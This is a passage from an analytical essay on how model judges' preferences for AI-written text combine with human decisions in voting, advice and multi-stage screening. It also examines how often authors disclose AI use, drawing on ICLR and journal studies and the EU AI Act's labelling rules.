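The first column of results follows the formula. Voting exaggerates whichever preference is ahead, and once there are three models, the two people can't change the outcome. The jump would be less sharp with real models and people, because models sometimes disagree and people share some tastes.

### When the model only advises

A model can influence the result without having a vote. Suppose a person chooses first, sees the model's choice, and switches in a share *s* of the cases where the two disagree. The AI text gains some pairs where only the model chose it and loses some where only the person did. If people switch at the same rate in both directions, the AI text's final share is the person's original share plus *s* times the gap between the model's share and the person's, so *s* plays the same role as *w*.

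Berger, Analytis and colleagues (*Beyond AI advice*, 2026) measured how often people switch to an AI's answer, using ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Weighted by how often each case arose, the overall rate is about 29%, almost the same as the 28.5% of differing grades that graders changed in the Ghanaian teaching programme.

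If the model's advice had a weight of 29%, GPT-4's product descriptions would win 51% of the choices. An AI adviser could thus narrowly reverse people's preference even if they overruled it most of the time.

The weight can be much higher. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job applicants with help from simulated models that favoured certain races. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people without AI help chose white and non-white applicants equally often. With a moderately biased model they followed its preference, and with a severely biased one they were only slightly less biased than the model. The applicants were equally qualified, so participants had little other basis for choosing. Someone choosing between two descriptions of the same product is in a similar position.

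Explanations can increase a model's influence without improving decisions. In a field experiment, Lane and Boussioux (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, gave 156 volunteer screeners GPT-4's recommendations, some with written reasons, on proposals for a global health challenge. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports that the reasons made screeners more likely to comply but didn't improve the quality of their decisions.

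Berger and colleagues instead recommend the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and a model judge separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the model's advice, mainly because people who had already chosen were reluctant to switch to the model's correct answer, whereas people working independently often reached it themselves. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) finds that the method is at least as accurate as a majority vote of human judges if the model is as accurate as they are.

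Greater accuracy doesn't necessarily reduce the influence of the model's preferences. If the two people choose independently, GPT-4's product descriptions would win 54% of the time under this arrangement, compared with 30% if three people voted.

### One stage after another

The calculation changes when people judge only what a model has passed, as in hiring. Suppose a model that sees no labels passes 60% of AI-made applications and 40% of human-made ones. Suppose recruiters who know the source then pass 40% of the AI-made applications that reach them and 50% of the human-made ones. Out of 100 of each, 24 AI-made and 20 human-made applications pass both stages.

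The model passes AI-made work at 1.5 times the rate of human-made work, and the recruiters pass it at 0.8 times the rate. Together, they pass AI-made work at 1.2 times the rate of human-made work (1.5 × 0.8), a 20% advantage despite the recruiters' penalty. To cancel the model's preference, the recruiters would have to pass AI-made work at only two-thirds the rate of human-made work.

In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) proved this rule for hiring decisions that favour one group of applicants over another. Their example shows that the order of the stages needn't matter. A company receives 100 applications, 10 of them from a minority group, interviews 20 people and hires two. If it gives minority applicants three times the usual chance at one stage and treats everyone equally at the other, the expected number of minority hires is 0.5, whether the preference applies to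 interviews or to hiring.

The outcome depends heavily on how strict each stage is. If ratings follow bell curves, the average penalty that Raj and colleagues found for creative writing means that AI-made work passes at 0.81 times the rate of human-made work when human judges pass half of the human-made work, but at 0.64 times the rate when they pass only a tenth. If a model screens the work first and passes AI-made work at 1.5 times the rate of human-made work, AI-made work would finish about 21% ahead in the lenient case and 4% behind in the strict one.

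A model's preference also has a larger effect when the cut-off is stricter. The model that passes 60% and 40% at a lenient cut-off would pass about 22% and 10% at a strict one, raising its ratio from 1.5 to 2.2. The stage that rejects the most work is therefore most likely to decide the outcome. *Multi-stage selection strategies* (1996), a simulation of hiring, also found that the effects of screening depended on how selective each stage was.

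### What a veto can't do

The recruiters in this example can reject anything the model passes, but they can't reverse its rejections. Even if they passed every human-made application they saw, only 40 in 100 would get through, because the model had already rejected the other 60.

People sometimes use a veto well. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who used an algorithm's risk score to help screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline. They followed the score less often when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

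A model's preference for AI writing is harder to catch. A recruiter who reads a good AI-written letter on a shortlist sees nothing wrong with it, and can't compare it with the human-written letter that should have been there instead.

### When the ratios stop multiplying

The multiplication rule requires second-stage pass rates measured only on work that has cleared the first stage. Rates measured on all the work can mislead. Suppose recruiters would pass 40% of all AI-made applications and 50% of all human-made ones, but rank the applications within each group exactly as the model does. The stricter judge then determines how many applications survive in each group. The recruiters are stricter on AI-made applications and the model is stricter on human-made ones, so 40 out of 100 survive in each group and neither has an advantage.

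Agreement between managers and the algorithm can also weaken the effect of a shortlist quota. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) used nearly 800,000 applications to eight US technology companies to simulate a rule that half of every shortlist must be women. Women made up 31% of applicants and 50% of the shortlist, but only 41% of finalists, even though the simulation assumed managers had no gender bias. To fill the quota, the algorithm had to accept women with lower scores than the men. Managers partly shared its criteria (average correlation 0.43), so they tended to rate those women lower too.

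A quota for human-written applications might work better. If the model gave them low scores only because of their style, and recruiters don't have the same preference, the quota would admit applicants whom recruiters rate as highly as the others. It would work less well if the low scores also reflected real weaknesses.

A fixed number of places at the second stage causes another problem, because each candidate's chances depend on who else got through. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) showed that two stages can each look fair and still produce an extremely unfair result together. For example, a model might pass AI-made and human-made reports at the same rate, but always pair a human-made report with a stronger AI-made one. A manager who picks the better report from each pair would judge every pair fairly but never choose a human-made report.

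The rule also fails if recruiters see the model's score, because their pass rates then depend partly on its preferences. If recruiters always follow the score, the model's 1.5 is unchanged. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) shows that when decision-makers stick too closely to a recommendation, withholding the score in uncertain cases can improve their decisions. But seeing a score can also make people resist it. The Ghanaian graders overrode GPT-4 more often when an answer was AI-written.

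### When only one stage sees the label

A ratio measured without labels no longer applies once the judge sees a label. In the next table, the invented label lowers the model's pass rate for AI-made work from 60% to 45%, and the recruiters' from 50% to 40%. For human-made work, the model's rate stays at 40% and the recruiters' at 50%, so 20 in 100 always pass both.

| Who sees the label | AI-made work surviving, per 100 | Ratio to human-made work |
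|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 1.50 |
| Recruiters only | 24 | 1.20 |
| Model only | 22.5 | 1.13 |
| Both | 18 | 0.90 |

Here, disclosed AI work is at a disadvantage only if the label is included at both stages. An applicant who tells the recruiter about using AI may therefore still benefit from a screening model that isn't given that information.

Hiding the AI label from one stage of judging may not remove the label's effect if that stage sees scores from an earlier one. Suppose people judge first, mark a report down because of its AI label, and pass it to a model with their score but without the label. The model's score could still reflect the penalty.

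*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how earlier scores affect model judges. Eight models graded 20 fairly good answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the answer as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark. Including this information lowered the acceptance rate by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1, while two Llama models showed no clear change. A warning to disregard the earlier score didn't reduce the effect in the one case where the researchers tried it. They tested only failing scores, so it's unclear whether a high human score would raise a model's rating.

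## What happens to disclosure as more judging passes to models?

An author who uses AI can often decide whether the judge finds out. Staying silent avoids the label penalty, and a model judge may still prefer the AI-written text. Authors therefore have an incentive to use AI without disclosing it.

Giving models more of the judging makes hiding AI use more attractive only if models penalise the AI label more than people do. They did when judging the Queneau exercises. But AI reviewers didn't significantly mark down scientific papers that disclosed only AI assistance, so researchers who used AI only that way would lose little by saying so. Researchers who had an AI agent run their experiments would lose more by disclosing it, at least with some of those reviewers.

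### When silence pays

An author who doesn't disclose AI use may be found out. Suppose disclosure lowers the author's score by *D* points, exposure lowers it by *E*, and the chance of exposure is *q*. On selfish grounds, silence is better when *qE* is less than *D*, which means *q* is below *D*/*E*. If exposure lowers the score by twice as much as disclosure, silence is better when the chance of exposure is below 50%. If exposure lowers it by five times as much, the threshold falls to 20%.

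Being found to have used AI without disclosing it probably harms an author most when they depend on the same audience for years. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, a health institution that disclosed its AI use at the start kept its credibility, while one whose AI use came out later lost trust. A job applicant has less to lose from being found out, because they will never meet most of the recruiters again.

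Rules can increase the penalty for being caught hiding AI use. Under a journal policy quoted in *Quotes from a Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading*, editors may reject or retract a paper whose authors hid their AI use. Disclosure can also protect authors. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) point out that an advance disclosure is useful evidence if a detector wrongly flags a paper for breaking a limit on AI use.

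### Do people suspect unlabelled text?

Silence would lose much of its appeal if readers assumed that unlabelled text came from a machine. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, put the effect of suspicion into a formula:

*I*ᵤ = *p*ₕ*I*ₕ + *p*ₐ*I*ₐ

*I*ₕ is the impression a sender makes when the reader knows the sender wrote the message unaided, and *I*ₐ is the impression when the reader knows AI wrote it. *p*ₕ and *p*ₐ are the probabilities the reader gives to these two cases, and they add up to 1. *I*ᵤ is the impression when the reader doesn't know who or what wrote it.

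Suppose a message would score 6 if readers knew a human wrote it and 4 if they knew AI did, and readers think there's a 25% chance that AI wrote it. If the sender says nothing, the message scores the weighted average, 5.5. Under this formula, someone who had AI write the whole message never gains by admitting it, because suspicion can't lower the score below the 4 they would get for admitting it. Someone who only had AI fix the grammar might gain. If admitting that scored 5.7, it would beat silence once readers put the chance of full AI authorship above 15%.

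Zhu and Molnar, at the University of Michigan, tested how suspicious people are. In their first experiment, 647 US adults read one of four emails: a thank-you note from a friend, a nanny's job application, a data analyst's cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a project. The researchers told one group that the sender had written the email alone and another that AI had generated it. They told a third group that it could be either, and told the fourth nothing about its source. Participants then rated the sender on ten traits, such as sincerity and trustworthiness.

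People rated senders much worse when they knew the sender had used AI. But people who knew nothing about the source gave almost the same ratings as people who knew a human had written the email. They behaved as if *p*ₐ were close to zero. Even when the researchers raised the possibility of AI, the ratings stayed closer to those for human writing than to those for AI writing.

Many of these readers had reason to be more suspicious, since 46% had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. The share of AI-written messages they received could differ from 46%, so the right level of suspicion is unknown, but it is presumably above zero.

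Seven months later, the researchers repeated the test with 654 people and new examples, including a dating profile and an apology for a cancelled dinner, and got the same results. In an article for The Conversation, Molnar reports that people who used AI at least every other day penalised disclosed use slightly less, but were no more likely to suspect AI use in unlabelled messages. Molnar told Dolan (2026), in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages*, that heavy users can come across as more articulate without being penalised "unless they admit that they used AI. And why would they?"

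Both experiments used imaginary messages, so nobody had anything at stake. The participants also rated the sender, not the quality of the text. Molnar suspects that academics are much warier than the general public, and is now testing whether high stakes, such as grades or hiring, make people more suspicious. Machine-learning experts rated abstracts higher when told their source, which fits this idea. Mohapatra and Pruthi say of the same experiment that readers given no source guessed at where the text came from instead of judging its quality. Disclosure may therefore help an author if readers are already suspicious, and hurt the author otherwise.

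### How often do authors disclose?

Disclosure rates differed between two conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi used a model to find and classify AI-use statements in 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. They found statements in 64% of the ICLR submissions and 40% of the EMNLP papers.

Most of these statements disclosed very little. At ICLR, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper, 16.1% mentioned code and 2.1% mentioned generating artificial data. When the researchers asked 109 computer scientists which uses authors should disclose, the order was nearly the reverse. Generating data ranked highest, at 4.02 on a 5-point scale, while editing was among the uses that respondents thought authors rarely needed to mention.

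Authors may have used AI mostly for editing, or they may have chosen to report the uses that seemed harmless. Nobody knows which, because the statements can't be checked against what the authors really did. Almost half of the ICLR statements also listed things the authors had *not* used AI for, which suggests many worried about what reviewers would assume.

Some disclosure statements probably give no information about the paper they appear in. One statement that AI had no part in the ideas or experiments appeared word for word in 95 submissions by different authors, and Pangram's detector classified it as AI-generated.

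Disclosure is much rarer in journals. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed AI help with writing. The share rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. But He and Bu estimate that by then about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

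The 40-to-1 figure is rough. He and Bu divided the estimated proportion of AI content in the papers by the share of papers with a disclosure; they didn't identify individual authors who failed to disclose AI use. Their word-based method can mistake formulaic or non-native English for AI writing. They also looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements, although many journals want them in a separate section before the references. Even if the true ratio is well below 40, most AI use could still be undisclosed.

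Having an AI policy made little visible difference. About 70% of the 5,114 journals in the main analysis had one, nearly always requiring disclosure, but AI content grew just as fast in those journals as in the rest. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, about the share expected if policies had no effect. However, He and Bu didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers.

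ICLR also had a disclosure rule in 2026, which covered any use of a language model. The large gap between the conference and the journals may have more to do with the field, since machine-learning researchers have less reason to be embarrassed about using AI. The ICLR papers also came later, when AI use was more common.

### Why writers keep quiet

*What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (Fang and Lee, 2025) lists factors that might affect whether a writer discloses AI use: how easily readers could detect it, the penalty for hiding it, what readers would think, how many other writers disclose, and personal factors such as how much the writer values openness. The paper draws these factors from earlier research and doesn't test how they combine.

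In a follow-up study, *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) asked 727 people to imagine being the reader or the writer of various texts and say whether the writer should disclose the AI's help. Readers thought disclosure necessary more often than writers did. Both groups were more likely to want it when the writer had copied a lot of AI text or couldn't have produced the work without AI. The writer's level of effort made no significant difference.

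When a writer let the AI take the lead, readers were more likely to think disclosure necessary, but writers were less likely to. If real writers think the same way, they will be least likely to disclose voluntarily in some of the cases where readers most want them to. However, the participants were reacting to imaginary situations, and nobody observed what they do with their own work.

Readers also penalize writers for the disclosure they say they want. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) showed 547 people a work email or social media post about remote work. Participants said it was important to disclose AI help, yet found the message less trustworthy and less authentic when they learned of it. These responses are consistent, since people may want to know about AI help so that they can give the message less weight. But a writer who expects this reaction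 has a good reason not to disclose.

### What ICLR's new rule changes

ICLR made an AI-use section compulsory for 2027. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to report AI help with tasks such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments, implementing methods and interpreting results. It only recommends reporting help with editing or with drafting parts of the paper.

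The list sensibly puts the research ahead of the prose. But authors needn't disclose the kind of help that would give a paper the AI style some model judges prefer, so that advantage could stay hidden even if the rule worked perfectly.

An early sample suggests that authors now report much more. Leysen and colleagues read the statements in 160 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions, all of which had the required section.

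| The most that authors reported | Papers |
|---|---|
| Writing, including translation, literature searches and figures | 61 |
| Code | 37 |
| Research help, such as ideas or analysis | 37 |
| An AI agent doing research work largely on its own | 24 |
| AI only as part of the method studied | 1 |

None of the 160 papers reported using no AI. If 2% of all submissions had done so, a sample this large would very probably have included one. Ninety-eight papers (61%) reported help beyond the first row, whereas 16.1% of the previous year's statements mentioned code.

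The two counts aren't exactly comparable, and the new rule may not explain all of the difference. AI agents improved a great deal between the two deadlines, so authors probably had more to report. The sample also can't show how many authors understated what their AI did.

ICLR now requires reviewers to disclose AI use as well. Under its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, anyone who uses a model for a review must also submit their original assessment, written without AI, and their exchanges with the model. Organisers could then see how the model changed the review. But reviewers have their own reasons not to disclose AI use, and at ICML 2026 far fewer admitted to breaking the ban on models than the detector's results implied.

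### What the EU's labelling duty covers

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Under them, an organisation or professional must label AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. Even then, they needn't label it if a person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility.

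Most of the work in the experiments on AI labels and AI writing therefore falls outside the duty. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) gives AI-generated fantasy novels as an example of text that needs no label. Its other examples include a consultant's advice to a client and product descriptions that make no claims about matters such as health or safety. Private correspondence and texts that circulate only within an organisation don't count as published, which presumably exempts cover letters.

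The exception for human-reviewed text could cover less text as models take over more checking. The Commission says that automated review doesn't count as human review, and neither does quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the substance. A news site that replaced its editors with a model would have to start labelling its AI-written political news. A text also loses the exception if AI substantially changes it after an editor has approved it.

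Companies that provide AI systems have a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in what their systems generate, whether or not it concerns the public interest. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* exempts source code and standard editing, and gives systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU gave companies until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection work together, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*.

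These marks could eventually change the author's choice more than the visible labels do. A screening system that read them would identify a cover letter as AI-written even if the applicant didn't disclose it, and the recruiter might never see the mark. This is speculation, since there's no evidence yet that screening systems read the marks, and a mark in text may not survive heavy rewriting.

### If everyone discloses

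When every author discloses some AI use, the presence of a disclosure no longer distinguishes papers. The ICLR 2027 sample suggests that the conference has nearly reached this point. Authors still differ in how much they report, and the 24 papers that described an AI agent stand out from the 61 that reported using AI only for writing.

Authors may therefore be tempted to understate their AI use instead of hiding it. Vague wording makes this easy. Leysen and colleagues note that most real disclosure statements say AI "assisted" or "helped", which could describe almost any share of the work. For example, an author can truthfully write that AI assisted with the experiments even if an agent ran nearly all of them.

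Equal penalties cancel out when papers compete for a fixed number of places, but not when readers can choose to read less. If every new novel carried an AI label and readers liked all of them a little less, they might buy fewer novels.

Widespread disclosure might also make people mind AI use less, but there is little evidence for this. No one has measured the penalty well over time, and in the Michigan experiments frequent AI users marked disclosed messages down only slightly less than others did.

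### Hiding the statement from the judge

Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences keep requiring the disclosure statement but consider hiding it from AI reviewers. Peer review often hides authors' names to keep them from influencing the rating. If the reviewer never sees the statement, an honest one can't lower the rating, and authors have less reason to be vague.

Mohapatra and Pruthi would hide much less. They suggest masking disclosures of language help during review, because these can reveal that an author isn't a native English speaker. They want the submission form to include a field where reviewers and area chairs can see uses that matter more to the research. The disagreement is about whether AI use is relevant to a paper's quality.

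A conference could use the disclosure statement without letting it affect scores by giving it to someone who checks code and data but doesn't score the paper. ICLR's current arrangement makes this harder because the statement is part of the paper that reviewers read. Nobody has compared the two arrangements, so it's unknown whether authors would disclose more if reviewers didn't see the statement.

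Withholding the disclosure statement would remove the label penalty but leave any preference the model has for AI-written text, so it wouldn't help people who write without AI.

### When people are the final audience

Models may choose which products, articles or books people see, but people still decide what to buy and read. Their preferences about the text itself should still have some influence, because a business can measure them. A shop whose model picks descriptions that customers dislike may notice that it sells less, and can then change the model. But the shop has to test the rejected descriptions on customers too, or it won't find out that one of them would have sold more.

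Preferences about who wrote a text are easier to defeat, because readers can't act on them without a label or a good guess. In a Trusting News survey of over 6,000 people, cited by Fang and colleagues, 93.8% of news readers wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. But the Michigan participants rarely suspected AI use in unlabelled messages, and readers of the health messages in *The Disclosure Dilemma* didn't suspect undisclosed AI either.

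Even when work is labeled as AI-made, people don't always act on the preferences they state. Learning that AI was involved hurt fundraising letters but didn't change what readers would pay for a story's ending. If that contrast holds more widely, human preferences will matter most where people care whether the person addressing them is sincere, and less where they mainly want the product. This is a forecast from separate studies, because no experiment has followed the same work from a model's selection to real customers.

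People's taste in writing could matter even less if a shopping assistant does the buying. The customer might never read the product description and would judge only the product that arrives. The seller would then have a strong reason to write for the assistant, and any disclosure of AI use would be about a text the customer never sees. A novel is different because the text is the product, and a disappointed reader can avoid the author's next book.
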